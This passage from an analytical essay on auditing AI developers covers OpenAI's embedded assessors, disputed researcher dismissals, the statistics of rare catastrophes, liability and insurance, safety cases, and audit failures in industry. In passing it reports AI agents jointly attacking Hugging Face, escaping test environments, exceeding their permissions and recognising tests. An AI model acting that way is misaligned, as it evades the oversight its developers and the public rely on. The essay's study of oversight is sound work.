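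OpenAI published its own ideas for such standards on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that they included time for a company to fix problems before assessors' findings are published. This delay is clearly sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since they can't undo that and waiting would only postpone the embarrassment.

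On 29 September, President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia had signed. The one-page document includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It does not specify how much evaluators would see or whom they would report to. A company could probably satisfy the pledge with anything from a level 1 audit to a permanent team of inspectors.

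### The dismissals at OpenAI

Within about ten days of the accord, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that they believed the company had punished them for speaking about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a statement that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said he had never shared the company's intellectual property.

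OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In its full statement, included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear rules on sensitive information. It also cited a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' open letter, but did not describe it, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

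The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. But a company that wanted to get rid of critics would also accuse them without giving details. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. That record is a reason for suspicion, but it is not evidence about these three people.

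The dismissals could make audits less effective even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers, but may also censor themselves. Staff who don't know why OpenAI dismissed their colleagues will probably stay silent when an auditor asks an awkward question. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an approved auditor would protect honest employees and make it easier for the company to prove a real breach.

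### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI kept outside evaluation, which the three had feared it might abandon. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They will check whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Transluce will judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so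 its work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

This is more access than most outsiders have had, but an employee could see more. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all. None can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any staff OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

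UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, states that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo would have trouble checking that promise, because it can't see what OpenAI withholds.

Some of the terms favour Apollo. If it learns something from an employee and cannot confirm it independently, it may publish the information only if OpenAI formally vouches for it. But if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo may also describe the limits of its access in general. Readers can then give the findings less weight, much as investors do when an accountant's report contains reservations.

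Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* mainly criticises the programme for not providing the employee-level access that Altman had promised. It also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo is checking claims about models, and Transluce is looking at whether certain tests are good enough. A compliance review of the kind Homewood and colleagues describe would be the obvious addition. OpenAI could permit one fairly easily, since a reviewer could do much of it with approval records and release checklists, without access to the code.

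Under Brundage and colleagues' definitions, Apollo's project resembles level 2 in its length and use of training records, but its narrow scope is closer to level 1. Neither level can rule out deliberate fraud.

### Permanent inspectors

Because there are so few developers, a government could keep a team at each of five AI companies all year, whereas the FSC could never station an inspector in every certified forest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept inspectors at American nuclear plants. If the higher assurance levels cost about $5 million a year per developer, covering all five would cost $25 million, half of the lowest amount that Koivula and Tlaie expected their proposed fund to raise.

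Finding enough evaluators would be harder. Placing six at each of five companies would take 30 people, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC.

In the deterrence formula, a permanent team raises the audit probability to nearly 100%. That doubles the chance of catching a cheat compared with an auditor who examines a safeguard in half of all years. In the earlier example, with 5% detection, the necessary penalty would fall from $400 million to $200 million. Raising detection back to 80% as well would reduce it to $12.5 million. So a month a year with full access could well be worth more than a permanent team with restricted access.

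Being there all year can also improve detection. A resident evaluator can ask about an odd alert while people still remember it, and managers have no scheduled visit to prepare for. She might have heard about the agents' messages in late May 2026, weeks before the attack. But some of OpenAI's own staff knew about the messages and didn't prevent what followed, so she would also have needed the authority to demand an answer.

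Bank supervision shows that inspectors can be present and still fail. An American regulator kept a team of examiners at Wells Fargo for years while the bank's employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. The regulator's own review in 2017 found that examiners had known of complaints by 2010 and had not followed them up properly.

AI companies also work too fast for any resident team to follow by reading. When tens of thousands of agents run at once, evaluators need software to choose which records a person reads, and METR's experience suggests that this software still makes many mistakes. Evaluators can check the software by reading a random sample of records themselves and by planting a few known problems to see whether it finds them.

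An auditor can check a developer's logs against its computing bills, which the developer doesn't wholly control. If a cloud provider charged for 100,000 chips and the logs account for only 80,000, the auditor knows how much work is missing from the logs, but not what that work was. A developer that owns its data centres has no such bill, but the auditor could compare its logs with its electricity bills.

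## Rare catastrophes and the limits of a good record

Even an auditor who could read every log would learn mostly about what had already happened. That is enough for common harms, because a certifier can count them, change a rule and count again. A certifier can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, and can infer little about its likelihood from a clean record.

### Counting common harms

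Suppose loggers have cut too close to a stream at 10% of a scheme's sites. An auditor who visits 100 sites at random should find about ten breaches. The standard error, which measures how much her estimate would typically vary by chance, is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or three percentage points. About 95% of samples give an estimate within two standard errors of the real rate, so hers will probably be within six points. With 400 visits, it would probably be within three.

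A scheme can learn from numbers like these. If it requires loggers to mark the protected strip with paint, and breaches fall from 10% to 5% between two rounds of 400 visits, the drop is unlikely to be luck. If the breach rate doesn't change, the scheme can try something else. Outsiders can also catch a scheme that isn't working when the harm is chronic. If chemical plants hadn't released toxic substances every year, economists couldn't have tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution.

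### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that an AI developer causes a catastrophe in a given year. If p never changes and each year is independent of the others, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance of happening. The boundary is where:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so np ≈ 3, and the highest risk consistent with the record is:

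p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that a developer's annual risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 developer-years (one developer working for one year) without a catastrophe. Five developers would need 600 years to accumulate that record. Even a risk of 1 in 1,000 is not especially safe, because five developers at exactly that level would have a 14% chance of at least one catastrophe over 30 years.

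Doctors use the same rule when a treatment has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for groups of more than 30 patients. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors. After 100 patients with no cardiac arrests, the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

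That 3% is an upper limit, and the likeliest risk is lower. Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which gives 0.4% for the hospital. Five AI developers have accumulated roughly 15 developer-years since the first frontier safety framework appeared in 2023. This is too few for the 3/n shortcut, but the full equation gives an upper limit of 18%, and the best-estimate formula gives 2.7%. Both numbers leave out everything else people know about AI, so neither is a forecast.

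Self-driving cars have the same problem. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND calculation that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, the RAND report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to prove their safety through test driving alone. A carmaker can gather evidence faster by putting more cars on the road. Adding frontier developers would also produce evidence faster, but each one would add to the risk.

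### Why 600 years is optimistic

The calculation assumes that p stays the same, but developers release new models every few months, and a clean year with one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Even a change meant to improve safety can add risk. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that fixing one software fault can introduce a worse one. They see no way to be confident in the fix except to run the changed program for a long time without seeing it cause a failure.

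The years also have to be independent. AI developers hire one another's staff and use similar training methods, so they could share a hidden flaw. If they did, a clean year at each of five developers could provide little more evidence than a clean year at one, and the 600 years could rise towards 3,000. Counting individual AI agents instead of developers doesn't solve this, because agents can act together. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face together, so they were hardly independent trials.

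A good record also depends on someone noticing when things go wrong. When a study reports that a drug caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and for how long. Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins only when it searched its old test records.

Nobody judges a developer by its record alone. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, makes this point about cars. Carmakers take many precautions before the first drive, so the sensible question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had.

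In AI, a clean record is fairly useful as evidence against a large risk of catastrophe, but almost useless for telling a small risk from a very small one. If experts were evenly split between an annual risk of 5% and one of 1 in 10,000, then 15 developer-years without a catastrophe should lower the chance they give the higher figure from 50% to 32%. If they were instead split between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the same record should lower it only to 49.7%.

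### Harm greater than the company is worth

A developer that cannot learn from past catastrophes might still fear having to pay for one. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why this fear stops growing once the harm exceeds the company's assets. Lawyers call someone "judgment-proof" if he can't pay everything a court orders him to. A person with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because he can lose only $30,000 either way.

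A hypothetical developer has $1 trillion in assets and a 0.1% annual chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion, because it can lose no more than its assets. A safeguard that halved the risk for $800 million a year would be worth $5 billion a year to society but only $500 million to the developer, so the developer would refuse to pay for it.

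This assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for any harm it causes. Shavell found that a negligence rule creates stronger incentives, because a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing. If courts count the $800 million safeguard as reasonable care, the developer will buy it, because installing it removes its whole $1 billion expected loss. But if the same protection cost $2 billion, the developer would still refuse.

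Not everyone agrees that limited assets always lead to too little care. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that under certain conditions they can lead to too much, though never when precautions reduce only the size of the harm. One reason is that a bankrupt company can't hand over money it has already spent on safety, so its victims in effect pay for part of that spending, but only if the accident happens. At a 0.1% risk, that subsidy is worth a tenth of a cent per dollar spent on safety, too little to change the example.

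A better objection, from Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is that Shavell's model considers only a company's current wealth. Trout doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. On mid-2025 figures, Trout thought the largest technology companies could easily absorb a $20 billion liability, and that competition for market share and founders' overconfidence distorted their decisions more than any inability to pay. That may be right for a $20 billion accident, but no company could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe. Still, a larger penalty may not slow executives who think they are racing to decide humanity's future.

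### Insurance and liability shields

An insurer could correct the developer's incentives by charging it for the full risk. The developer has little reason to buy such a policy, though, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. A government would have to make the insurance compulsory.

Compulsory insurance works well in Shavell's model if the insurer can see how careful the developer is and charge a careless one more. If the insurer can't see this, a fully covered developer no longer risks losing even its own assets, and the model predicts that it will take no care. Developers' restrictions on outside evaluators could therefore make compulsory insurance counterproductive. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also considers excluding companies with too few assets, which would exclude every company if the potential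 harm were $10 trillion.

The insurance industry isn't big enough to cover the loss either. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage, or 0.2% of the harm in the example. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude nuclear harm, war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure.

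Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes, provided by a specialised insurer, ideally one owned by the developers. American nuclear operators already share accident costs in a similar way. The insurer could pay only for the smaller catastrophes, but Trout expects that efforts to prevent these would also help prevent worse ones, to the extent that they share causes. Better protection against model theft is a plausible example of such an effort.

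Trout also suggests that the government could charge developers a tax-like fee for the cover that no insurer can sell. At a 0.1% risk, the developer would pay $10 billion a year, and it would buy the $800 million safeguard to halve its bill. But if the true risk were 0.01%, the right charge would be only $1 billion. Officials couldn't tell from a clean record which risk estimate is correct, so they would have to assess the safeguards directly.

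Some proposals would limit liability instead. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes capping it well above what developers could pay and requiring them to carry insurance. Bankruptcy already caps what developers pay at a lower level, so this cap would give them less protection than it might seem to. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues think the promise of a cap could persuade developers to adopt strict safety standards, though they warn that capping the payment does not limit the harm.

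The same arithmetic limits what legislators can get in return for a liability shield, such as the one Ball proposed for certified developers. A shield against an expected loss of $1 billion a year is worth about that much to a developer. The developer won't accept a standard that costs more just to get the shield, even if the standard would prevent far more harm.

A liability shield also weakens deterrence more for some harms than for others. Developers can pay for most everyday harm in full, so shielding them from those claims removes a penalty roughly equal to the damage. For the $10 trillion catastrophe, the penalty was only a tenth of the damage even without a shield. On deterrence alone, legislators should be more reluctant to give up the everyday claims, although a shield against catastrophe claims would still deprive victims of whatever the developer could have paid them.

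Shavell's other remedies depend less on a company's wealth. A regulator can require a safeguard before anyone suffers harm, and managers may fear prison even if their company has no assets left to lose.

### Near misses

If catastrophes are too rare to count, investigators can count near misses, events that could have caused harm but by luck did not. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care units in India, cites an old estimate by Heinrich that workplaces have 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. People came to call this ratio a law, though it was only an estimate.

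A near miss that could develop into a catastrophe is a precursor, and it allows a simple calculation:

annual risk ≈ precursors per year × chance that each one becomes a catastrophe

Suppose AI agents escape from test environments 20 times a year across the industry, and each escape has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. The annual risk from escapes is then 0.2%. The 1 in 10,000 is a guess, but a certifier can help reduce the risk without knowing the true figure. If developers halve the number of escapes, they halve the risk, provided the remaining escapes are no more dangerous.

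This only works if the precursor could lead to the catastrophe. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse could, as Three Mile Island showed. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers after staff overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. An independent panel found that BP had taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its hazardous processes were safe too, but preventing injuries such as falls and cuts doesn't prevent staff from overfilling a tower.

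Similarly, a fall in the number of court cases invented by chatbots does not show that the risk of a pandemic has fallen, because inventing a case is not a step towards a biological attack. It would be much better to count how often people get past a model's filters on dangerous pathogens. Counting precursors also requires staff to recognise them, which OpenAI's staff failed to do with the agents' messages, and it is impossible for a catastrophe that nobody has imagined.

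Punishing companies for near misses could make any count of near misses useless, because staff would stop reporting them. American pilots get some protection from penalties if they promptly report an honest mistake to a system that NASA runs. An AI certifier could likewise treat a reported escape as information, and find a company in breach for concealing one.

### Stress tests

Testers can estimate how dangerous an escape is without waiting for a real one. They could put an agent in a copy of a company's network, switch off one safeguard and see whether the others contain it. If the others contain it in all of 1,000 independent trials, the rule of three puts their chance of failure below 0.3% per escape. With 20 escapes a year, the annual risk could still be as high as 6%. Showing that the annual risk is below 0.1% would take 60,000 trials without a failure, which is a lot but far more practical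 than waiting 600 years.

Computers are now fast enough for this kind of testing, but *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy. Developers would learn little about the real network from 60,000 trials on an unrealistic one, especially if the model recognised the test.

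Fixing the faults found in testing brings smaller and smaller gains in reliability. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total running time grew almost twelvefold. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

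Stress tests also cover only the situations their designers thought to include. The Federal Reserve's severe test for American banks in February 2020 had unemployment rising to 10%, but actual unemployment exceeded 14% in April. An AI stress test could likewise miss the attack that matters, but is still a good way to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

### Safety cases

A safety case uses test results and other evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. An AI developer might claim that its model won't help an amateur start an epidemic because filters block dangerous questions, staff investigate suspicious accounts and the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge. The developer would then have to provide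 evidence for each of these reasons. This is better than pointing to a clean record because it gives critics specific reasons to challenge about why the catastrophe should not happen.

Assuming that safeguards fail independently can also understate the risk. If an attacker must defeat three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, he has a 0.1% chance of defeating all three. A separate 1% chance that he steals a password that disables all of them raises the total to about 1.1%.

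The argument in a safety case may also be wrong. Suppose one estimates the annual risk at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious mistake and the true risk is 1 in 50. The overall risk is then about 1 in 900. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible mistake, so the developer would gain more from a reviewer who tries to find flaws in the argument than from further tests that support it.

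Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly start too late, with tests of a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because test planes didn't crash. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to consider hazards before training begins and to keep revising the safety case until they retire the model. Otherwise the safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to justify what the company was going to do anyway. A certifier could reduce this danger by checking whether the company ever changed its plans because of the safety case.

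Bishop argues that engineers can make stronger claims about safety-critical software if they also count protections outside the software and the correction of faults after failures. For AI, outside protections could include companies that screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Correcting faults is less helpful, because although a developer can learn from a small failure, a correction made after a $10 trillion failure comes too late to prevent that harm.

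### Borrowing risk thresholds

Another way to make AI safety more rigorous is to set a maximum acceptable risk. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, where government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that their products are safe enough. AI companies mostly govern themselves, using loosely defined conditions and responses.

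The aviation threshold in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. At that rate, one critical system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. However, the threshold excluded software faults, which are the most relevant to AI.

Nuclear reliability requirements have also become stricter than the evidence can support. The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor was allowed to fail at most once in every 10 million times the plant needed it. A later British design called for at most one failure in a billion, but Littlewood and Strigini saw no matching progress in engineers' ability to prove such reliability. They accused aviation authorities of requiring a very low failure rate, admitting that nobody could prove it, and then accepting weaker evidence.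 Some people called this account a caricature, but an AI certifier could easily do the same by checking a developer's procedures, which are easy to audit, and treating the result as proof that the risk is tiny.

Thresholds work better for a reactor than they would for an AI model. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their reliability and combine the results into an estimate for the whole plant. AI developers can measure how often a filter or monitor fails, but they can't yet break a model's own behaviour into parts they can measure and combine like this.

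An unproven threshold can still be useful, because a government that sets one must say how much danger it will accept. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that authorities could openly set a less demanding target for a new system's early years. A government that said it would tolerate a 1% annual risk from AI would face a furious argument, but the public would at least know the risk it was being asked to accept.

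### Everyday harms from AI

AI also causes chronic harm, which certifiers can learn from much as forest certifiers do. Models often write insecure code, invent company policies and help criminals produce convincing scams. Trout believes that insurance already covers most small, frequent accidents, and that competition pushes developers to fix faults that annoy customers. A certifier could therefore add most by counting common harms to outsiders, such as scams, because insurance and competition put less pressure on developers to prevent them.

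Suppose a certifier samples 10,000 tasks at random and finds that agents exceeded their permissions in 1% of them, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. If the developer changes its training and the rate in a new sample falls to 0.7%, the improvement is probably real. The certifier could then recommend the change to other developers and check within weeks whether it worked for them too. Some of these small breaches may also be precursors to something much worse, so reducing them could lower the risk of a catastrophe, though nobody can yet measure by how much.

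## Certified sites that failed, and the Bangladesh Accord

A certifier that is good at reducing common harms can still miss a rare catastrophe, in other industries as well as in AI. Several of the worst industrial disasters of the 2010s happened at sites that auditors had recently visited, and in some cases the auditors had approved the thing that failed.

### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. The Italian certifier RINA had issued the factory an SA8000 certificate three weeks earlier, as Zaheer reported in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (2012). SA8000 is a working-conditions standard published by the nonprofit Social Accountability International. It covers health and safety as well as issues such as child labour and wages, so fire exits were within the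 audit's scope.

A press report in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* describes a building with barred windows and only one open exit. RINA told the Centre in response that the factory had met the standard when its auditors visited about two months before the fire, and that conditions seemed to have changed since. The main buyer, the German retailer KiK, also relied on audits. KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) says an independent auditor examined the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety findings remained.

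RINA could be right about the exits, since a manager can unlock a door for a visit and lock it again. But bars on windows are harder to remove and refit in two months.

In September 2020 a Karachi court found that the fire was arson. It sentenced two former workers of a political party to death and four of the factory's gatekeepers to life in prison, though an appeal court later acquitted the gatekeepers. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* objected that the owners received no sentence. In Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012*, a Pakistani labour researcher alleged that the owners had sealed the exits and stored chemicals in the basement. The arson verdict doesn't explain why so many people couldn't get out, which an auditor should have been able to foresee.

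Social Accountability International had the power to sanction certifiers, but it suspended RINA's SA8000 work in Pakistan only after the fire, too late to protect the workers.

### One floor of Rana Plaza

Seven months later, on 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed on the people working in its garment factories. The Clean Clothes Campaign puts the death toll at 1,134. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had done a social audit (an inspection of working conditions) on one floor in June 2012.

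*More for show than safety*, by ECCHR, a human rights group that helps people bring legal cases against companies, alleges that the auditors ignored professional standards and failed to report child labour and discrimination. Several groups complained to the German government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018), that office ruled out joint responsibility for the collapse because the audit had not covered the building's structure.

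That seems a fair answer to whether the auditors broke their instructions, but it doesn't explain why anyone would commission a safety check that didn't cover whether the building was structurally sound. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* argues that choices about an audit's scope are easy to overlook because they often look like technical details.

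A Bangladeshi government inquiry blamed the collapse on poor materials, illegally added floors and vibration from heavy generators. Cracks had appeared the day before, and an engineer had warned that the building was unsafe. A bank on a lower floor sent its staff home, but garment managers ordered their workers back the next morning. Police filed murder charges against the owner and dozens of others in 2015, and the trial was still going on ten years later.

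### The dam at Brumadinho

Mines often store tailings, the wet waste from processing ore, behind dams. On 25 January 2019, a tailings dam collapsed at an iron-ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil. The mud killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn babies. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron-ore producers.

Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certifier separate from TÜV Rheinland, had declared the dam stable, so this time the audit had covered the relevant risk. Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) explains that Brazilian mines must submit a stability declaration for each dam twice a year and must stop operating any dam that lacks one.

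A dam's safety factor is its strength divided by the load on it. At 1.0, the dam is about to fail. Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD relied on a factor of 1.09, a margin of 9%. If the engineers had overestimated the strength by 10%, the real factor would have been 1.09 ÷ 1.1, or 0.99. A German court has asked a professor of geotechnical engineering to assess whether 1.09 was enough.

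Vale hired a panel of engineers to find the physical cause. *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) concluded that the dam was only "marginally stable". After slow internal movement and heavy rain, the loose, waterlogged tailings suddenly lost their strength and flowed like a liquid. The slope collapsed in less than ten seconds. Radar, water-pressure gauges and other instruments had detected no significant change beforehand, and a drone video from a week earlier showed nothing wrong.

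The cause is still disputed. According to Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho*, a federal police report attributed the collapse to drilling that injected water into the dam, but the panel had concluded that the drilling could not have triggered it.

Much of the case against TÜV SÜD remains allegation. Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais say that its staff knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD* reports a claim by the people suing the company that internal messages from May 2018 warned of losing Vale's contracts if it refused to certify the dam. TÜV SÜD denies responsibility and says that the dam was stable when its engineers certified it, that they followed Brazilian rules, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety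 problem.

The client may also have hidden evidence. The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* notes that Brazil's mining agency accused Vale of withholding information that could have prevented the disaster. In 2023 Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle American charges. SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023) alleged that Vale told investors that all its dams were certified as stable, although the dam that collapsed had failed to meet international standards for years. Vale neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Insurance Journal's *Brazil Miner Vale to Pay $56M to Settle SEC Charges* (2023).

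Nearly eight years after the collapse, no court has decided whether TÜV SÜD is liable, and auditors who expect such long delays have less reason to fear a verdict. About 1,500 people are seeking roughly €600 million in Munich, where judges began hearing the company's engineers on 2 December 2026 and expect to rule in 2027. In Brazil, Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026) reports that criminal hearings against Vale, TÜV SÜD and former staff will run until May 2027. Prosecutors in Munich have yet to bring charges, which ECCHR criticizes in *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*.

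If the prosecutors are right, the declaration's legal force may have made things worse. A refusal to issue it could have forced Vale to stop operating the dam, so Vale had a strong reason to pressure the auditor it was paying. Compulsory AI audits would give developers a similar reason to pressure their auditors. This is another argument for changing who pays the auditor, as the Gujarat experiment did.

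### Boeing's work for its own regulator

A government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, so this is not a case of private certification. But the FAA had long allowed Boeing employees to do much of the approval work on its behalf. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

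In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in development, and many FAA staff did not fully understand the change. In 2020, investigators for the majority on the House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that Boeing employees had conflicts of interest when they acted on the agency's behalf. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

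After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency sent pilots a warning and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened five months after the first.

Delegation is attractive for AI because the developer's staff know the model best. But the FAA could at least overrule Boeing, and most AI developers have no regulator with that power.

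### Four kinds of failure

These cases went wrong in different ways, and some in more than one.

| | Wrong scope | Weak independence | Concealed evidence | Known hazard left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali Enterprises | No, the standard included fire safety | Not established | Possible, if managers unlocked exits for the visit | Campaigners allege it |
| Rana Plaza | Yes, the audit left out the structure | Not established | Not established | Yes, cracks appeared the day before |
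| Brumadinho | No | Prosecutors allege it, and TÜV SÜD denies it | Brazil's mining agency reported it | Prosecutors allege it |
| 737 MAX | No, the FAA had to approve the whole plane | Yes, according to congressional investigators | Boeing admitted it | Yes, after the first crash |

Each failure needs its own remedy. A more honest auditor would not have saved anyone at Rana Plaza, because she still would not have been told to inspect the columns. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to be free to widen an audit when they notice a problem, and that freedom would have given a social auditor some reason to ask about the building. Changing how auditors are paid could make them more independent, but it wouldn't reveal a document that the client had hidden. Once people know about a hazard, further inspection achieves little unless someone can stop the work.

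Another weakness, illustrated by RINA's defence, is that a true finding can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that every AI audit state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and that a conclusion lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. A serious incident or a new model would also trigger a fresh review. This would work well for changes the auditor can detect, such as a new version of a model, but it would not have helped if someone locked a door after the auditor left.

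The attack on Hugging Face fits the last column of the table, since OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' messages weeks earlier.

Only Brumadinho closely resembles the hardest problem in AI, a catastrophe that arrives without visible warning, and even there the engineers had calculated that the safety margin was thin. In Karachi and Dhaka the dangers were locked exits and cracked walls, which a careful visitor could have recognized without statistics. The failures happened mainly because the people who could have seen the danger did not look or could not make anyone act, rather than because a rare event was impossible to foresee. AI auditors would have the same weaknesses, and their job would be harder.

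### What a list of disasters leaves out

These cases can show how audits fail, but not how often, because disasters get far more attention than averted disasters. The Rana Plaza collapse is widely known, but few people would hear about a factory that stayed standing because an inspector had the owner remove a generator from the roof.

Judging whether certification works requires failure rates for both certified and uncertified sites. If 5,000 certified factories had two deadly fires in ten years and 5,000 similar uncertified factories had ten, certification would look fairly effective. If the uncertified factories also had two, it would look useless. Reporters could write the same two damning stories about certified factories that burned down in either case.

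Fatal collapses, like AI catastrophes, are too rare for us to learn much from most such comparisons. A more practical test is whether inspectors find dangerous faults and owners then repair them. The evidence on this from Bangladesh is unusually good.

### How the Bangladesh Accord worked

In May 2013, weeks after the collapse of Rana Plaza, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. About 200 brands eventually joined, most of them European. The Accord covered more than 1,600 factories with roughly two million workers.

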